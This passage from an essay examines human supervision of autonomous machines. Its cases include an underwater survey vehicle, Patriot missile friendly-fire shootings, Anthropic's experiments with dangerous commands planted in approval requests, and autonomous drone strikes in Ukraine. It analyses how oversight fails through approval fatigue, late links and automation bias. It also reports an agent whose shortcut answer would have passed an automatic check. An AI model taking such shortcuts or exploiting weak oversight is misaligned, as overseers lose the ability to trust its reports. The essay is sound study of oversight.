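*Reserve staff* shorten the queue without changing how people make each decision. But each person could complete only two answers in two minutes, so the company would need 50 people to answer all 100 cars in that time, and only one or two on an ordinary day. The others would need training, practice and other work that they could drop immediately, and people who spend most of their time waiting may become inattentive. Staff on call at home are cheaper but arrive later. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. This should help with coordination, but a specialist who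 joins after twenty minutes cannot shorten the earlier waits.

With a *limit on fleet size*, the company plans for the surge instead of the average. The largest fleet that keeps every wait tolerable is

number of staff × longest tolerable wait ÷ time per answer

Two people who take 45 seconds per answer can clear 26 requests in ten minutes. If every car might ask for help at once and a longer wait would be dangerous, they should supervise no more than 26 cars. Based on average workload alone, they could supervise about 186 while busy at most 70% of the time. Preparing for the surge therefore means cutting the fleet by about six-sevenths or employing about seven times as many people.

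A temporary limit costs less. A company could withdraw some of its cars before a forecast storm or a fireworks show, but not before an unexpected power cut. Until April 2026, California's regulators could suspend a company's whole permit but could not order it to run a smaller fleet. In 2023, they had to negotiate a voluntary 50% reduction with Cruise, another driverless taxi company, after its cars blocked emergency vehicles. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the provisions on remote staff in a draft of the new rules would also have required companies to work out a maximum number of vehicles. San Francisco has asked for emergency plans with requirements that increase as the fleet grows.

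The formula also shows that where machines wait for help greatly affects how many of them people can supervise. If the cars could reach a parking space before asking for help, an hour's wait might be only inconvenient, and the same two people could supervise 160 of them.

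## When does supervision exist in name only?

Supervisors can have no effect on what their machines do, even when a company gives each of them a manageable number. A *counterfactual test* can detect this nominal supervision by checking, for each action, whether the supervisor could have changed the outcome with the information, time, authority and communications link they had.

The test resembles *meaningful human control*, a standard from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as the capacity to make informed choices in time to influence what a system does, and adds that those choices must really shape the result. A bad outcome does not by itself mean that supervision was nominal. If the operator of the pipeline vehicle receives a clear picture of an old shell, has ten minutes to think and lets the vehicle approach anyway, the supervision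 is real but the decision is poor. Limits written in advance also pass the test if different limits would have led to a different action.

An operator who approves every request without reading it could, in theory, have refused. To avoid counting such cases as supervision, a team can estimate how often its arrangement really stops a bad action:

*s* = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *e* × *l* × *j*

Here *s* is the share of bad actions the arrangement stops, and *b* is the share the written limits prevent by themselves. For the remaining bad actions, *e* is the chance that the machine refers the action to a person, *l* is the chance that the report and the answer both arrive in time, and *j* is the chance that the person decides correctly on the evidence sent. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the limits prevent 80% of bad actions and the other three chances are 50% each, live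 supervision stops only one in eight of the rest, raising *s* from 80% to 82.5%.

### Five ways to fail

| Failure | Example from the pipeline survey | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| The intent is too vague to bind | "Take no unnecessary risks near the pipe" rules out nothing that the software can identify | *b* |
| The machine never raises the exception | The software labels a shell a boulder and carries on | *e* |
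| The answer arrives late | A refusal reaches the vehicle after it has dropped its ballast | *l* |
| The machine treats silence as consent | An outage blocks the veto, and the vehicle starts its detour | *l* |
| The person approves automatically | The operator accepts the fortieth detour without opening the sonar image | *j* |

Some products allow only nominal supervision by design. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 software agents and reports that users of five of them could not easily intervene or steer once a task had started. Users can still restrict what such an agent may do before it starts, but they have little say in what comes up during the run. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users who had reached a usage limit.

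A veto over a poor link can fail even if the operator makes no mistakes. Suppose the pipeline vehicle announces every detour and allows thirty seconds for a veto, but the link is available only 60% of the time and outages last for many minutes. The operator can stop at most 60 bad detours in 100, and one who recognises only half of the bad ones will stop 30. Resending a message helps if the link loses messages independently, since at least one of three copies will arrive 94% of the time if each has a 60% chance. It doesn't help during an outage that outlasts the thirty seconds. If outages tend to coincide with trouble, as they did for the robots in the underground search, the link will be available for fewer than 60% of bad detours.

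### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority can lack real authority when they know less than the person making the proposals. For example, a director who can't assess an engineer's recommendation will usually approve it, because rejecting it blindly would be no better. The engineer then has real authority, although the director still has formal authority.

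The pipeline operator is in the same position as the director. The operator may refuse any request, but must judge it from the few words the vehicle's software selects. If the operator knows enough to judge one request in five independently, the software in effect decides the other four.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an extreme form of this problem in industrial plants, where a person monitoring a computer's decisions can face "an impossible task". When engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and consider more factors. The person therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear which to believe when the person and the computer disagree.

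People can still hold real authority, however. The vehicle has better information about the seabed in front of it, but the team knows why the owner wants the survey and which losses the owner would accept. This is a good reason for people to concentrate on goals and limits, which they know more about than the machine does. They would lose this advantage if they let a language model draft the instructions and signed them without working out what the instructions implied.

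### Too early or too late

Even well-informed supervisors have to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this choice for a proposed air traffic control system in which pilots would pick their own routes and controllers would handle only exceptions. They gathered four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a static radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. In the scenario, one aircraft had announced a climb and shortly afterwards lost its radio and altitude reporting.

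The controllers considered a series of weaker and weaker interventions:

- Taking charge of all the incoming aircraft would have created "a mad scramble".
- Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages.
- Taking over only the leading aircraft might have put them in the path of others that were still choosing their own routes.
- A general warning would have said little, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

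One controller finally asked, "do we have to do anything?" The group never agreed on an answer and ended up with an option that left them no control over the situation.

Dekker and Woods conclude that managing by exception puts people in a double bind. Early on, they lack the evidence to justify taking back control, and they would have to restrict many aircraft because they can't tell which ones the problem will affect. By the time they have the evidence, they have little time to use it. Experience may not help much, because an early intervention removes any evidence of whether it was necessary. An alarm doesn't solve the problem either, since its designers must choose a threshold and will typically set it too early or too late.

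The study involved one small group and a hypothetical system, so it can't show how often supervisors would get stuck. But the controllers averaged nearly fourteen years of experience and had no hard time limit, and real traffic would probably have made the choice harder.

Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continually report how hard it is working to keep things on target. This would work even over the pipeline vehicle's link, because one byte in each status message could give the thruster power needed to stay on course. An operator who saw that power climb from 40% to 80% could ask about the cause before the vehicle reached any limit.

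### What watching does to people

People who rarely intervene also get worse at it. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring a plant may handle it like a beginner. Beginners tend to overcorrect, so the plant's output swings around its target instead of moving smoothly to it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

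Operators also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The pipeline operator may have less than a minute to make sense of a 24-byte report after an hour of silence.

Supervisors' attention is also unreliable. Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so.

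*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, and reports no experiment of its own. Its practical recommendations include letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Its final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

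A reliable machine also makes people less inclined to question it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) defines *automation bias* as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly and do whatever the machine recommends. In the simulated drone missions described earlier, which used very small groups, the operators who managed by exception performed best on several measures but also showed signs of automation bias.

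People can remain active supervisors as they gain experience. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble.

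That interpretation is plausible, but the figures do not prove it. A user who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise when users stop approving each step, even if they are no more vigilant. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to go on alone. The study does not report how many interruptions prevented harm. These users also had a nearly perfect link, since they could stop the agent from their keyboards at any moment. Someone supervising a vehicle on the seabed can also stop approving each step, but may be unable to interrupt it.

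### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the opening weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* that its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in far more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is more likely.

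The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because a power fault had disabled its equipment without warning the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had only a limited picture of the airspace.

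The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They had the formal authority and just enough time to change the outcome. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and everything on their screen supported firing, so in practice the software's classification mostly determined their decision.

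Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the order would also cause a launch. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

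American Patriot units made eleven engagements in that phase of the war, nine of them successful ones against enemy missiles. The other two are 18% of the total, but with so few events that rate is very uncertain. It also does not measure the risk to each friendly aircraft that a battery tracked.

The causes lay in the crews' training and operating protocol. Hawley reported in 2007 that earlier tests had revealed the classification errors, but that this information was not included in training. Crews practised routine drills instead of judging doubtful cases. A Pentagon advisory board, quoted by MIT Technology Review, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. Hawley concluded that the required "positive human control" often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect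 fully automated.

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such per-action approval. In Hawley's words, the decision took the Patriot "out of the fight". The batteries launched nothing more in that war, and luckily no more missiles came.

### Who takes the blame?

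An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the officer who had given the order, because the officer had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, an operator can absorb the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) apply the idea to software agents. They argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the knowledge, visibility or control to do the job. Even with a pause button, users can't reliably prevent failures if they can't tell when to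 press it.

The charge that supervision exists in name only seems especially serious for people who supervise a machine's goals rather than each action, because they sign the instructions and may be out of contact when something goes wrong. Defenders of the arrangement can reply that approving each action is often just as empty, and leaves a record that someone approved every mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

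Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and approve the agent's commands. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

| Who checked the planted command | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
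| Automated check | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |
| Caught only by the testers | 6 of 1,053 | 0.6% |

The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding human approvals to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. Over a link that works 60% of the time, a person who did as well as the testers could veto only about 8% of dangerous actions.

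Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The company also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may judge plans more carefully than single steps, but most single steps are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

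Other evidence is less favourable to standing instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

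The group that set rules in advance blocked less of the overreach than the group that approved each action, by 20 percentage points. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and the other 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

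Judging by these figures, the people who approved each action stopped roughly 60% of the overreach, which is far better than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies differed in the kinds of action people reviewed and in how often bad ones appeared. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many ordinary ones. Per-action approval may therefore work fairly well when bad actions are common but badly when they are rare, as they would be with a good machine.

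Yan's result gives the survey team reason to be wary of long lists of exceptions. A seemingly cautious instruction to ask about anything unusual leaves the decision for later, when the link may be down. The team needs to settle as many cases as it can with a clear permission or prohibition, and keep "ask" for cases where the team's answer would depend on what the vehicle finds.

The reply to the charge of scapegoating therefore succeeds only in part. It shows that requiring approval for each action does not guarantee real supervision, but not that an absent supervisor provides it. Applying the counterfactual test to each person involved would assign blame more fairly. The survey team could have ranked its priorities differently, so it should answer for the two silty kilometres that its vehicle skipped. It should not answer for a shell that the software never reported, unless it knew or should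 have known that the software often missed shells. Otherwise, the people who chose, tested or sold the software were in a better position to prevent the failure. Passi and Singh similarly want organisations to assign oversight only to people who have the time, training and authority for it.

### Auditing the supervisor

An organisation can measure most of the quantities in the formula, but no single audit covers them all.

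*Planted test cases* measure *j*, the chance that a person decides correctly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending reviewers proposals that contain a material error and blocking any approved ones from taking effect. The pipeline team could mix a few false requests into an operator's shift, such as a request to detour through a marked wreck. This would show whether the operator approves requests automatically, but it would not reveal exceptions that the vehicle never raises, because every test begins with a request. Requests created on the ship also do not test the communications link.

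Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling operators that some requests are planted as tests reduces this problem, but people who expect tests may pay more attention than usual, and frequent tests would then overstate *j*. Small samples can also mislead, since an operator who catches all 20 planted errors might still miss as many as 14% in the long run.

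*Random review of ordinary decisions*, the sampling described earlier, measures *e* by finding cases that the machine should have referred but didn't. The review can wait until the vehicle has surfaced, but the software must not be able to predict which decisions a person will check. The review also exposes vague instructions, because reviewers will find actions that broke no rule but that nobody wanted. Its main weakness is still that it finds rare errors slowly.

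In a more ambitious version, the machine would predict before each decision what a person would say if asked, and act on that prediction. A person would then review a small random sample of the decisions, and the machine would learn from the answers. The reviewer could take days over each case, so a slow link would hardly matter. But the prediction might be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where advice is most valuable, and no one would have a chance to stop an action before the machine took it. Like revising the limits between dives, the review would improve only later decisions.

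*Override records* list every refusal, correction and interruption, with the times when the person sent it and the machine received it. They measure *l* by showing how many answers arrived too late. They can also reveal careless approval. If a sonar image takes half a minute to reach the ship and the operator approves after four seconds, the operator didn't wait for it. A record with no overrides could mean that the machine was excellent or that nobody was paying attention, and planted cases can help determine which.

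*Review after contact returns* shows what the machine did while nobody could reach it, including every action that went ahead because silence counted as consent. It comes too late to prevent anything on that mission, and it can take a lot of work. In a system described by Passi and Singh, five software agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone checking how they reached the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

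Checking only the result is quicker but can be misleading. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, and an automatic check would have passed it. The researchers read the record and found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is unreliable, because the explanation can be incomplete or wrong. The survey team should therefore compare the vehicle's report with raw sonar and navigation data, at least for a sample of the dive.

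Suppose these audits show that the vehicle refers half of the cases it should, that 60% of answers arrive in time, and that the operator judges 80% of requests correctly. Live supervision then stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of the bad actions that the limits allow. Perfect judgment by the operator would raise this to 30%, a perfect link to 40%, and perfect referral by the vehicle to 48%, provided the extra reports did not overload the operator. Improving the operator's judgment therefore helps least in this example, although a reprimand for the operator may be the easiest response to an accident.

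## Can this kind of supervision justify autonomous attacks when links are jammed?

When jamming cuts the link to an armed drone, its operator can no longer approve an attack or call one off. Some military writers therefore want commanders to decide before launch what a weapon may attack, where and until when, and then let it attack alone within those limits. Others argue that a weapon that is out of contact should not attack at all, or at least not attack people.

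### What has happened in Ukraine

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, Center for Strategic and International Studies, July 2026). *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Petraeus and Flanagan, 2026) reports that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that jamming or false signals will disrupt the link within minutes.

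The usual remedy for jamming is *terminal guidance*. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone finishes the attack even if the link fails. Michael Carey writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the pilot's part often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes twenty seconds to cover 500 metres, so a decision made at that distance is about twenty seconds old when the drone strikes. With the link down, nobody can stop the attack if an ambulance pulls up in that time, but a person has seen and chosen that particular target.

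Two reported attacks went further. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). They sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The story became public only in June 2026, and Kokhanovskyy has an interest in promoting it. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that Kokhanovskyy wants to change those rules.

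The other attack left more evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

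Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and drones of this kind had cameras but no antennas. Investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer inside. Its memory was unencrypted, so they could see pictures of the terrain along the route and code for the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. The account comes from one side of the war, and the wreckage reporters saw was from two other drones, but the missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone.

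They also mean that the drone's designers, rather than jamming, took away an operator's chance to intervene in Zaporizhzhia. They left out the radio, so no one could recall the drone. Jamming may explain that choice, but a drone with a radio could have received a recall whenever the jamming lapsed.

### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

Bondar and Mande wrote in their CSIS paper that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". They meant a machine that receives only a goal and then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies a target, and chooses how to strike it, all with onboard computing. They thought Russia had come closest with a drone called the V2U. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) summarises Ukrainian intelligence that the V2U searches for and selects targets by itself.

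The American military's definition of an autonomous weapon system is much easier to meet. A weapon qualifies if it selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, even if a person drew its route.

| Drone | Who chose the target | Autonomous weapon system? | End-to-end autonomy in regular use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | No | No |
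| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | The software, from whatever was in the area | Yes, if the account is accurate | No, a single test |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia | People chose the petrol station, and the software chose what to hit there | Probably | No, people programmed the course |

The CSIS judgement and the reports of autonomous killing can therefore both be right. The terms shift in meaning even within the CSIS paper, which later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Bondar told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

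So the evidence is weakest for the clearest example of a machine choosing whom to kill. The better-documented attack was more like a guided missile strike, because people had already chosen the location.

### Deciding before launch

David Petraeus, a retired American general, and his co-author Flanagan treat autonomy as a problem of command design. They expect commanders to spend less time controlling machines during a battle and more time specifying beforehand what the machines may and must not do, and how they should respond to unexpected conditions. Like the pipeline team, a commander would set boundaries, time limits and conditions for aborting. In their example, weapons may attack armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor but need a person's confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

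When the link fails, no confirmation can arrive, so the hospital rule's exception becomes a ban on attacks near the hospital. This is a safe way for the rule to fail, but an enemy who discovers it could park there and jam the link.

Petraeus and Flanagan would leave some decisions to people in every kind of war, including when to escalate and whether a strike serves its political purpose. They warn that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could respond to each other's attacks and, within minutes, produce a major exchange that no commander had authorised. Geographic limits alone would not prevent this, because every attack could fall within them. Limiting how many attacks a formation may make before it regains contact would at least slow the exchange.

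Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an article for the Modern War Institute, arguing that last-minute human control is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van. A soldier who sees a white van has to judge from its movements, timing and surroundings whether it is the right one. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. When the situation is too new for a model, a tired soldier with seconds to decide may not do any better.

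Any rule for attacking the van must balance missed threats against attacks on innocent people. Santoro wants commanders to settle that balance beforehand instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 white vans carry explosives, and the software recognises 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would attack 18 dangerous vans and 49 harmless ones. A commander who saw this result before launch should refuse to authorise the attacks. This supports Santoro's claim that the calculation belongs at the design stage, and it also shows that the right decision at that stage is to prohibit attacks on some targets.

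Santoro still wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, and to step in when they see them. They can't do this for a weapon out of contact, so jamming removes one of the two safeguards in the proposal.

In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) also asks the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

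### Carey's map

Carey starts from the premise that approving each action requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. At the front in Ukraine, jamming breaks the link, and where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review. Carey says an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* also describes the danger that armies in Ukraine may keep human approval in name after the number of targets has made it meaningless.

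Carey would therefore hold a commander responsible for two decisions that a person has enough time and information to make. One is the choice of *program*, meaning all the instructions a weapon has before the moment of attack: the classes of target it may engage, the rules it applies and how much autonomy it has. The precedent is Aegis, an air-defence system on warships. The commander of an Aegis ship selects among prepared sets of rules, called doctrines, with different levels of autonomy for different expected threats, rather than approving every interception. For example, a commander might allow automatic fire at fast missiles skimming the sea but require approval to fire at anything that flies like an airliner.

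Aegis is a limited precedent, as Carey acknowledges. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew for each weapon system, so its commander can change the program as the situation changes. An attack drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field in a single flight, and nobody can change its program if the link is down. Programming it as if it were over the village for the whole flight would give up most of the benefit of autonomy.

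In the other decision, commanders would map the battlefield by dividing it into cells, classifying the risk in each, and setting a temporary *autonomy ceiling*, the most freedom a weapon may have there. Each type of weapon would have a certified rating for each program. The table shows an invented map for a drone with a standard rating.

| Cell | What the staff know at 05:45 | Autonomy ceiling | What the drone may do without a link |
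|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | A friendly platoon is there | No attacks | Fly across |
| Village | Some residents have stayed | Attacks only with an operator's approval | Fly across and record |
| Open fields | No civilians or friendly troops | Standard-rated drones may attack armoured vehicles from 06:00 to 07:00 | Attack armoured vehicles until 07:00 |
| Road past a field hospital | Patients and ambulances | Only top-rated drones may attack without approval | Fly across and record |
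| Wood | Nobody has looked | No attacks until somebody has | Fly across |

Suppose the drone takes off at 06:10 and loses its link five minutes later. It sees an armoured vehicle in the village and only records it. At 06:40 it sees another in the open fields and may attack. If it is still searching at 07:00, the window closes and it switches to its most restrictive mode. The drone changes programs when it crosses a line or reaches a time that the staff loaded before launch, so it needs no message.

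Armies already control fire in similar ways. Commanders permit certain attacks for a set time within an area called a *kill box*, and they forbid them within a no-fire area. Carey presents the scheme as an extension of these measures.

Like any geographic limit, the boundaries work only if the drone can locate itself accurately. Its motion sensors keep working under jamming, but the position they give becomes less accurate over time. Suppose the open fields form a one-kilometre square surrounded by stricter cells, and the drone's position could be wrong by 150 metres. To be safe, it must stay 150 metres inside every edge, which leaves 700 by 700 metres, or 49% of the cell. With an error of 300 metres, only 16% is left. A finely divided map therefore requires much more accurate navigation than a coarse one. False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because they could make a drone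 over the village calculate a position over the fields. Comparing the ground with stored pictures, as the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did, offers some protection.

### Where the map can fail

Civilians, such as a family fleeing along a farm track, may enter a cell after launch. Suppose they enter one empty cell in 100 each hour. A staff that opens 200 empty cells for an hour should expect civilians to enter about two of them. A fifteen-minute window would cut the expected number to about 0.5, but a drone that took ten minutes to arrive would have only five minutes to search.

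Even a correct map can't settle every case. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Carey argues that these judgements depend largely on location: where civilians are and what a strike in a given place would risk. This is reasonable for a tank in an empty field. But critics quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) point to subtler cues, such as signs that a soldier is surrendering, unconscious or wounded. A soldier can surrender in any cell of the map, and the map won't show it. Nor can a map be used to weigh the value of destroying a broken-down vehicle against the danger to a person sheltering behind it.

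Certification may also be weak. As with Remote Agent, about 3,000 independent trials without an error would show only that a drone probably attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the objects it should leave alone. Petraeus and Flanagan say Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, so repeating the trials for each update would require more than 200 a day. The enemy would still try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover.

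A certificate can still be useful if it states when a weapon tends to fail. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certification partly because it would make developers reveal their design choices before winning a contract. But commanders also need to know about the weapon's likely failures, and the Patriot crews' training did not cover them.

Drawing the map can also become routine. Carey cites an estimate that the zone dominated by drones reaches about 25 kilometres on each side of the front. A 20-kilometre stretch of front would therefore have 500 cells of one square kilometre on each side. A commander who reviewed one side in an hour would spend about seven seconds on each cell, which is no better than the hurried approvals Carey criticises. At five minutes per cell, the review would take nearly 42 hours.

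Carey replies that a staff can make the cells large enough to review properly. Squares five kilometres on a side would leave only 20 cells, giving the commander three minutes for each. But large cells are rarely free of civilians. If each square kilometre has a 10% chance of containing civilians, independently of the others, a block of 25 has only a 7% chance of containing none. People cluster in towns, so the real chance of an empty block would be higher, but most large cells near towns would still need a low ceiling.

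Carey would also welcome maps drafted by AI if people still decided on the cells. But a commander with seven seconds per cell will mostly accept the draft, and so will again have formal authority but little real authority. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will use such systems as an excuse to give up responsibility for judgement. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, warn that there are limits to how far people should systematise collective violence. A grid of coloured squares could make it easier to authorise killing without thinking about any particular person.

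Still, a map leaves a better record than a hurried approval. It would show who set each boundary, when they set it and when it expired, so investigators could ask whether the staff had classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon deserved its rating. Santoro adds that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intent, and that the same distinctions could apply to the people who design, test and buy weapons.

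Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that this would be enough. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and it is hard under current law to assign blame for deaths that nobody specifically intended. When a jammed drone attacks behind enemy lines, it may also be impossible to verify what it saw, because a drone that explodes usually destroys its own record. Investigators learned so much in Zaporizhzhia partly because some of the drones failed to explode. A second machine might have to record each attack and return with the recording to make Carey's questions answerable.

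None of these limits stops a commander who wants to attack civilian objects. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol stations and recruitment centres. If they are right, targeting the petrol station was not a software error. The deaths also occurred because the drone hit a wall on the way to its target, so a careful map would have to show the risk along the whole approach as well as at the target.

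### The case for staying in contact

Ray Ramos, a former leader of an American Ranger platoon, rejects autonomous attacks in ground combat because of a mistake he made. *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) describes a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009 that had already lasted twenty hours. Radio intercepts showed enemy fighters closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

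Ramos accepts that software could have helped by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions, but he argues that letting it make the decision would be a mistake because ground combat requires judgement that AI cannot supply. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and social cues to infer what people intend, whereas software compares patterns of pixels with those in its training data. Enemies also disguise themselves to defeat such comparisons. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little that could cause errors.

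Heller (2023) replies that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no fear. Real soldiers are often biased, frightened and exhausted, and Heller expects that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do. Ramos's story supports the point about real soldiers. The claim that AI can never judge is hard to prove, since it rests on what AI struggles with now.

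The argument is stronger if it concerns what happens after a mistake. Ramos learned of the error at once from a panicked radio call and could act on it. A drone that made the same mistake while out of contact would have received no such call, and every other drone with the same software might have repeated the mistake.

An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that people eventually judge a technology by how it performs under defined conditions, and cites driverless taxis, which had lower rates of serious crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. But those results depend on crash records kept by the company and the authorities. An army that can't find out what its jammed drones attacked can't measure their performance in the same way.

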